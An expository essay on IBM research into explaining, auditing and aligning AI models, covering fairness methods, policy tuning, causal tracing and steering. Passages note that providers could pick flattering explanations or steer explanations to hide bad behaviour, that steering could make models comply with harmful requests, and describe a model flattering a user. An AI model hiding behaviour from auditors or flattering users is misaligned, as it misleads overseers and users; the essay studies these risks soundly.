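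A developer can still use the results. In one test, a classifier had to predict people's professions from their biographies after training on data in which gender revealed the profession. With the language model Gemma-2-9B, its accuracy on balanced data was 70.8%. Yin and colleagues used CircuitLasso to rank the features, removed the gender-related ones by hand and retrained the classifier, which raised accuracy to 96.9%. But a simpler probing method reached 95.0%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on CircuitLasso.

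### Do the explanations help the people they are for?

The loan case is a hypothetical scenario, so it doesn't show whether different users need different explanations. A bank could test this by showing similar cases and contrastive explanations to both officers and applicants. If they do need different explanations, officers should catch more bad recommendations with similar cases, and applicants should do better on their next application with contrastive explanations. The FICO contest measured how much explanations helped, but only for a data scientist.

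Monteiro Paes and colleagues evaluated IBM's explanation methods for language models partly by surveying 88 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company, who compared pairs of highlighted news articles. When asked which explanation better captured how the model wrote its summary, 57% chose the one that used text similarity and 35% chose the one that used the model's probabilities. Yet the researchers' automated tests had led them to recommend probabilities where available. The practitioners also rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, although the two had performed almost equally in the deletion tests. In the paper's first version, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) reported no significant preference between sentence-level explanations and ones refined to smaller units. The survey covered only one type of user, and participants did not have to make decisions using the explanations.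 It measured how faithful the explanations seemed, which the researchers acknowledge is different from how faithful they are.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, came closer to measuring usefulness. They tested whether an explanation of one model's answer helps another language model, GPT-5-mini, predict the first model's answer to a different question about the same passage. The test covered 1,204 pairs of questions and three small open models. The table gives the change in the percentage of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

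| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MExGen's top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Top sentence plus top word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Model's explanation after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Model's reasoning before answering | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

The form of an explanation clearly made a difference, which is consistent with Wei's position. But explanations were less useful when they gave the most important word as well as the most important sentence, which raises doubts about MExGen's last step, moving from sentences to words. When Hong and Roth had another model rewrite MExGen's findings as fluent prose, the gain was only about two points.

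The model's step-by-step reasoning helped most. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by 18.2 on average, so it mostly provided information about the passage rather than about Llama. Hong and Roth don't claim that people would benefit in the same way. Luss and colleagues had rejected this kind of test with human participants, arguing that people can't predict a language model's response. They used a language model as a judge partly because human evaluation is expensive.

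Matching an explanation to a profession may not be enough either. In the abstract of a talk, *Explanations for Experts via Guarantees and Domain Knowledge*, Eric Wong says that experts often don't know what to do with machine learning explanations, because the explanations have no clear exact meaning and don't fit the way experts think. For example, a doctor who sees a highlighted sentence in a patient's notes learns that deleting it would change the model's output, but doesn't learn a medical reason for that output.

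Pitt HexAI Lab's notes on Wei's 2025 interview don't cover how to personalise explanations or use them to guide a model's reasoning. A possible starting point for reasoning is Wei and colleagues' suggestion, in the ICX360 paper, to treat a model's written reasoning as extra context for its final answer. A method like MExGen could then score each step, which might help a developer find steps that had no effect on the answer, or an early mistake that determined it.

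### Choosing the flattering explanation

A wider range of explanations also gives the provider more to choose from. Suppose either change alone would have led the bank's network to approve Bob: lower debt payments or a different postcode. Both explanations are true, but the bank could tell him only about the debt payments. A faithfulness test would confirm that lowering them reverses the decision. Such tests can detect a false explanation, but not the omission of a true one. Bob is especially exposed to such omissions because, as Arya and colleagues note, a data scientist usually picks the explanation method for the user.

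Explanations of language models leave similar room for choice. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues ranked the parts of news articles with different scalarizers, the rankings based on probabilities correlated with those based on text similarity at only 0.43 to 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A provider could compute both and publish the one that looks better. Their survey suggests that readers wouldn't necessarily prefer the explanation that does better in automated tests.

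A model's explanations of itself need checking too. Randl and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that when a model generates a change that is supposed to alter its prediction, the change doesn't always do so. They solved this by generating many candidates and testing each one. Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, found that training can make self-explanations more faithful, and saw some signs that the improvement carries over to new tasks. Presumably a provider could also train a model to give more flattering explanations.

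Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that someone could steer post hoc explanations to hide bad behaviour. They suggest combining several types of explanation, since a misleading account that holds up under one method may fail under another. They also suggest that someone other than the developer should compute the explanations, choose which altered inputs to try and be allowed many queries. MExGen and CELL make this possible because they can work from text alone, whereas CircuitLasso would need the developer to give access to the model's internals. In Bob's case, a regulator could require the bank to disclose every small change that would have reversed the decision. If the bank used a small decision tree and published it, Bob could work out those changes himself.

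## How explanation, fairness and alignment to written rules fit together at IBM

A published decision tree would let Bob see why the bank rejected him, but it could still treat people like him unfairly, for instance if it learned from biased lending decisions. Explanation is therefore only part of what IBM's researchers mean by trustworthy AI. IBM Research's overview page *Trustworthy AI* also lists fairness, robustness, accountability and agreement with the values of the society that will use a system. Varshney's 2022 slides group these aims by the qualities of a trustworthy person, with fairness under reliability, and explainability and value alignment under openness.

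Wei's published work on fairness goes back to at least 2017 and has dealt with training data, the model and its outputs.

### Changing the data before training

In *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (2017), Calmon, Wei and colleagues proposed altering a dataset before anyone trains a model on it, the approach that the 2018 tutorial paper also covered. Deleting the columns for race and gender isn't enough, because other variables, such as a postcode, can stand in for them. Their method instead makes random changes to some of the records. In the version they applied to criminal records, the problem is to

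minimise Δ(altered data, original data)

subject to two limits:

- |P(outcome in group 1) / P(outcome in group 2) − 1| ≤ ε, for every pair of groups and each outcome
- expected δ(original record, altered record) ≤ c, for every possible record

Δ measures how far the overall distribution of the data moves, and keeping it small keeps the data useful. δ assigns a penalty to each change to a record. The user chooses ε and c. With ε at 0.1, one group's rate can be at most 10% higher than another's, so 44% against 40% is acceptable and 50% against 40% is not.

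Without the limit on individual changes, the method could replace each person's record with one drawn at random from the whole population. All groups would then have the same outcomes and the overall distribution would stay the same, but a defendant's record would no longer describe that defendant.

Calmon and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 of the records ProPublica released with its investigation of COMPAS. The outcome was whether a person reoffended. They set a prohibitive penalty on changing "did not reoffend" to "reoffended", so almost all changes to the outcome were from "reoffended" to "did not reoffend".

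| Group | Reoffending in the original data | Reoffending in the altered data |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| Black women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

The men's rates ended up 10% above the white women's rate, the most the limit allows. To achieve this, the method had to erase nearly a third of the reoffences recorded for Black men. That might be justified if the police are quicker to arrest Black men for the same conduct, since the original data would then exaggerate the difference, but if the records are accurate, the change makes the data less true. Calmon and colleagues don't take a side, but say that the limits should reflect legal standards where these exist, such as the American "80% rule" on disparate impact, and otherwise consultation with experts and the people affected. The two limits can also be impossible to satisfy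 together. When c was 0.25, half the value used for the table, they found no solution with ε below about 0.2.

This kind of fairness makes explanation harder. New records go through a similar random alteration before they reach the model, so a 23-year-old defendant might be entered as someone aged 25 to 45. The explanation from even a perfectly readable tree would then be based on the wrong age.

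A later paper, with Wei as the last of four authors, avoids this problem by leaving the data unchanged. In *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021), Lawless, Dash and colleagues learned short sets of rules joined by "or", limiting both the complexity of the rules and how much error rates may differ between groups. A person can read the rules, and the reasons for a decision refer to the real record. The researchers report that on three datasets their rules could meet stricter fairness limits than other fair and readable models, with a modest loss of accuracy. They treat accuracy, fairness and interpretability as aims that belong together, calling the design of algorithms with all three "an important societal goal".

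Lawless and colleagues cite proofs that a model generally can't both equalise error rates across groups and give risk scores that mean the same thing for every group. Someone still has to choose what "fair" means, even when the model is a readable rule set, but people can read the rules to see what that choice led to.

### The same accuracy, different fairness

Unfairness is harder to see in language models. In *Your fairness may vary* (2021), Baldini, Wei and colleagues trained 14 language models to flag toxic comments. The models had between 12 million and 400 million parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts), which is tiny by today's standards. The two datasets were Jigsaw, which contained comments on news articles, and HateXplain, which contained posts from Twitter and the similar site Gab.

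They measured fairness by equalized odds. For religion, this means comparing texts that mention religion with texts that don't, on both the share of toxic texts the model catches and the share of harmless texts it wrongly flags. The larger of the two differences is the score, so zero is best. A high score could mean that the model wrongly flags more of the harmless texts that mention religion, or that it misses more of the toxic ones.

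Changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the training examples and some of the starting weights, could change a model's fairness while barely affecting its accuracy. On HateXplain, the balanced accuracy of one large model, DeBERTa-large, stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 whatever the seed, but its equalized odds score for religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the fairer version. With more training data, fairness on Jigsaw generally kept improving after accuracy had levelled off, but on the much smaller HateXplain, fairness went up and down. Larger models weren't consistently more or less fair.

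Baldini and colleagues then tried to repair the models by adjusting only their outputs. Wei led the 2020 paper that introduced one of their two methods, the Fair Score Transformer, which was designed for tabular data. It changes a model's predicted probabilities as little as possible while meeting a fairness limit. For the BERT model on the Jigsaw data, it cut the score from 0.18 to 0.08 for religion and from 0.10 to 0.05 for gender. The score for race fell only from 0.10 to 0.09, and the score for texts that mention LGBT people stayed at 0.15.

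This study groups comments by topic, so it doesn't show how the models treat comments written by religious people. Baldini and colleagues also disagreed with some of the toxicity labels. Still, the seed result is a good reason to measure fairness separately from accuracy and explanation. An explanation of one flagged comment might show that the word "Muslim" raised its toxicity score, but finding out whether the model makes that mistake more often than others requires counting errors over many comments.

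### From a policy document to a model's behaviour

Fairness limits are one kind of rule an organisation might want a model to follow. *Alignment Studio* (2024), by Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues, describes a system for tuning a language model to many other kinds of rule, including laws, social norms and company policies. Wei did not co-write the paper. Its nineteen authors are IBM colleagues, several of whom have written other papers with Wei.

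They compare the system to a building's heating system, where someone sets a temperature, a controller runs the furnace, and a sensor measures how warm it is. Their running example is a chatbot for IBM employees that should answer general questions while following the company's Business Conduct Guidelines. The guidelines run to 46 pages and contain 306 policies.

The system's Framers component turns the document into training material. Training on the raw text would teach a model the vocabulary of the policies but not how to apply them. So Framers takes questions, answers and summaries from the document and uses another language model to produce many more in the same style, which yielded about 76,000 usable training examples. It also produces short scenarios that comply with a policy, violate it or are ambiguous. In one compliant scenario, a friend asks an employee named Asha about a confidential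 deal and she politely declines to answer.

The Instructors component tunes the model on this material. If rules conflict, it can train a separate scoring model for each one, weight the scores, and reward the language model for a high total. The weights can depend on the context. Achintalwar and colleagues want people to set such priorities openly, and they quote the philosopher Seth Lazar's argument that governing users through a model's "inscrutable trade-offs" is illegitimate.

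The Auditors component tests the result, first on a small set of prepared cases and then by red-teaming, in which people write prompts designed to expose failures. The testers see answers from the tuned and untuned models side by side. If both models break a rule, the developers need more or better training data. If the untuned model gives the better answer, the training data may be poor or the rules may conflict.

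The published evidence for this is thin. Achintalwar and colleagues show a few pairs of answers from the untuned and tuned models and report no scores. In one pair, an employee asks what inside information about IBM's new venture fund to send to a brother who runs a start-up. The untuned model defines inside information, while the tuned one begins with "None" and explains why. The tuned answer is clearly better, but a few examples can't show how often the tuned model fails. The demonstration also used only ordinary training on example answers, so it didn't test the method for handling conflicting rules.

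Some of the same researchers, also without Wei, reported numerical results in a follow-up, *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text* (Padhi, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2024). They tuned a small open model, Mistral-7B, to the same guidelines. A second language model compared pairs of answers and chose the one more faithful to the policy. The tuned model won 60% to 62% of its comparisons, depending on the training method. A model that was trained on the raw text and could also look up a relevant passage won 52%.

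When the tuned models could also look up passages, they won only 39%, worse than the simpler method. Padhi and colleagues generated the test questions with the same process as the training data and considered a study with human judges infeasible. The tuning seems to have taught the models something about the guidelines, but the results don't show that employees would get reliable advice.

### Finding and adjusting the parts responsible

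Wei's own recent papers focus more on how to find and change what a model does than on where the rules come from. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026), Yan, Wei and colleagues look for the components of a model that most affect a chosen measure, such as accuracy or fairness.

One of their examples begins "The technician told the customer that she". A model that associates technicians with men will rate "could pay with cash", which makes the woman the customer, as more likely than "had completed the repair". The researchers run the model on this sentence and on a copy with "he" instead of "she", and record the model's internal values for the copy. Then they run the original sentence again, replacing the values in a few components with the recorded ones. If "had completed the repair" becomes relatively more likely, those components help to produce the stereotype.

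Earlier studies mostly tested one component or one layer at a time. Yan and colleagues found that changing two together can have a much larger or smaller effect than their separate effects would suggest. But there are far too many combinations to test them all. GPT-2 medium, which they used, has 384 attention heads (components that pass information between words), and the goal might be to find the best 38. Their algorithm gives each component a value from 0, meaning no change, to 1, meaning full replacement. It gradually adjusts all the values to increase the effect, while growing penalties push each value towards 0 or 1 and reduce the number of components selected.

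On one set of sentences, replacing the 10% of heads that the new method chose raised the odds of the non-stereotyped ending, relative to the stereotyped one, by 20.3% on average. Adding the best remaining head one at a time did slightly better, at 20.8%, but took almost six hours, compared with about a minute and a half for the new method. Ranking the heads by their individual effects reached 19.1% in under three minutes. The new method's lead over ranking was much larger when the researchers searched individual neurons instead of heads.

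The method handles only one measure at a time, which must be chosen in advance, and it may not find the best set of components. Most of the tests used GPT-2 or models of similar size. Other researchers have found that the places causal tracing identifies aren't always the best ones to edit. Many researchers still hope to use such diagnoses to repair models. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) covers causal tracing as one way to find the parts responsible for a behaviour.

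Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, including Wei (2026), provide a toolkit for the repair in *AI Steerability 360*. Developers can use it to change the prompt, retrain the weights, adjust the model's internal activity while it runs, or change how it picks words during decoding. They can also combine these methods and compare them on the same task.

In one demonstration, they steered Llama-2-7B away from flattery by calculating the average difference in its internal activity between flattering and other answers, then subtracting that difference as the model ran. A user who claimed to be a renowned researcher with a strong opinion asked whether the model agreed with a related claim. The original model agreed, while the steered one replied that it had no personal opinions and that there was no global consensus. The printed part of the steered model's reply doesn't choose either "agree"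 or "disagree", so the less flattering reply is also a less complete answer.

Miehling and colleagues used a steering method called PASTA, at several strengths, to increase a small model's attention to its instructions. Beyond a moderate strength, both the quality of the responses and the model's ability to follow the instructions fell. On a test of truthfulness, combining PASTA with a decoding method gave a better balance between true and informative answers than either method alone.

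Pitt HexAI Lab's notes on Wei's 2025 interview mention IBM work on combining explanation with steering "to evaluate model modifications", but give no details. As a hypothetical example, suppose a hospital steers a model because its summaries leave out patients' allergies. Staff could run an input-attribution method such as MExGen before and after steering, to check that the sentence about allergies now influences the summary and the sentence about medication still does. Miehling and colleagues worry about side effects that nobody thought to monitor. This comparison might reveal some of them, but their paper doesn't test the idea.

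### Who should choose the rules?

Achintalwar and colleagues argue that a single set of values can't suit every setting, although most providers of language models already tune them against common harms such as hate speech and profanity. A medical application shouldn't treat the names of body parts as obscene, and a system that processes customer complaints has to keep working when customers swear. They also mention a Chinese law that requires generated content to reflect "core socialist values". They say they may not agree with every example they list, but that "our personal values are not universal" and they shouldn't impose them on others. Varshney, one of the nineteen co-authors, makes the philosophical case in *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023), which criticises current alignment for moral absolutism and for centring Western philosophy, and draws on Hindu traditions of debate about right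 conduct to propose a more open approach.

The medical and complaints examples are convincing. The argument about power is weaker, because the people subject to the rules in *Alignment Studio* rarely choose them. Achintalwar and colleagues write that their approach gives communities a say, but the system starts from a policy that an organisation has already adopted. In their main example, the organisation is IBM and the users are its employees.

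There is a good case for letting model providers set at least some of the values. Established tests exist for common harms, but usually not for a company's own rules. A provider's minimum standard also protects people whose employer or government has bad rules. And a provider has no direct stake in a dispute between a bank and its customer, although it has commercial interests. The two approaches can coexist, since Achintalwar and colleagues describe their tuning as a further step after the provider's. But they don't think all of the provider's alignment is always desirable, and their method needs open models, which a customer can retune in either direction. Miehling and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use steering to make a model comply with harmful requests. They answer that people already exploit such methods and that studying them openly helps reduce the risk. They also say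 it isn't yet clear how to specify the target of steering, or who should specify it.

A company's rules can work against its users. In one example from *Alignment Studio*, a bank's chatbot must not mention competitors' products. If a customer asks where to find the cheapest loan, the policy may forbid the best answer for that customer. The tuned answer about the venture fund has a milder version of this problem. It sensibly advises employees with questions to consult IBM's lawyers, but those lawyers represent the company, and an employee in a dispute with IBM may need to know that. Better tuning would make these problems worse, because the model would follow the policy more faithfully.

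Written rules also leave things out. IBM's guidelines forbid employees to work for a competitor, but a model can't apply that rule without knowing which companies compete with IBM. Achintalwar and colleagues propose to supply such facts from structured databases, and they want the model to indicate when it lacks information. This helps with missing facts, but not with situations that a policy's writers never considered. Padhi and colleagues concede that a document may not cover every context and that a model may need further tuning.

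### Can an explanation show that a model complied?

Whether an auditor can trace an answer to a rule depends partly on where the rule is. If the bank puts "do not mention competitors" in the chatbot's prompt, an auditor can use MExGen to see whether deleting that line changes the answer. If the bank trains the rule into the weights, as Instructors does, there is no line to delete, and an explanation based on the prompt can only attribute the answer to Bob's question. Tuning a model to written rules can therefore make it follow the rules more closely but make their influence harder to trace. The auditor could also miss a rule in the prompt by using MExGen's option to skip standard instructions.

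An auditor with full access to the model could use causal tracing to look for the components that keep it from naming competitors. That would help explain how the model avoids the names, but it would not show whether it always does. It also would not show that the model applied the rule for the right reason, since a sentence can influence an answer even when the model misinterprets it.

A model complies with a rule only if every answer it might give does, but most explanations of language models cover one answer at a time. With a small decision tree, an auditor could check every branch against the bank's policy and prove that the tree complies. A rule such as "protect confidential information" can't be checked this way, because people can ask for a secret in endlessly many ways. For such rules, the IBM group relies on continued testing, which Achintalwar and colleagues say should go on for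 as long as people use the model.
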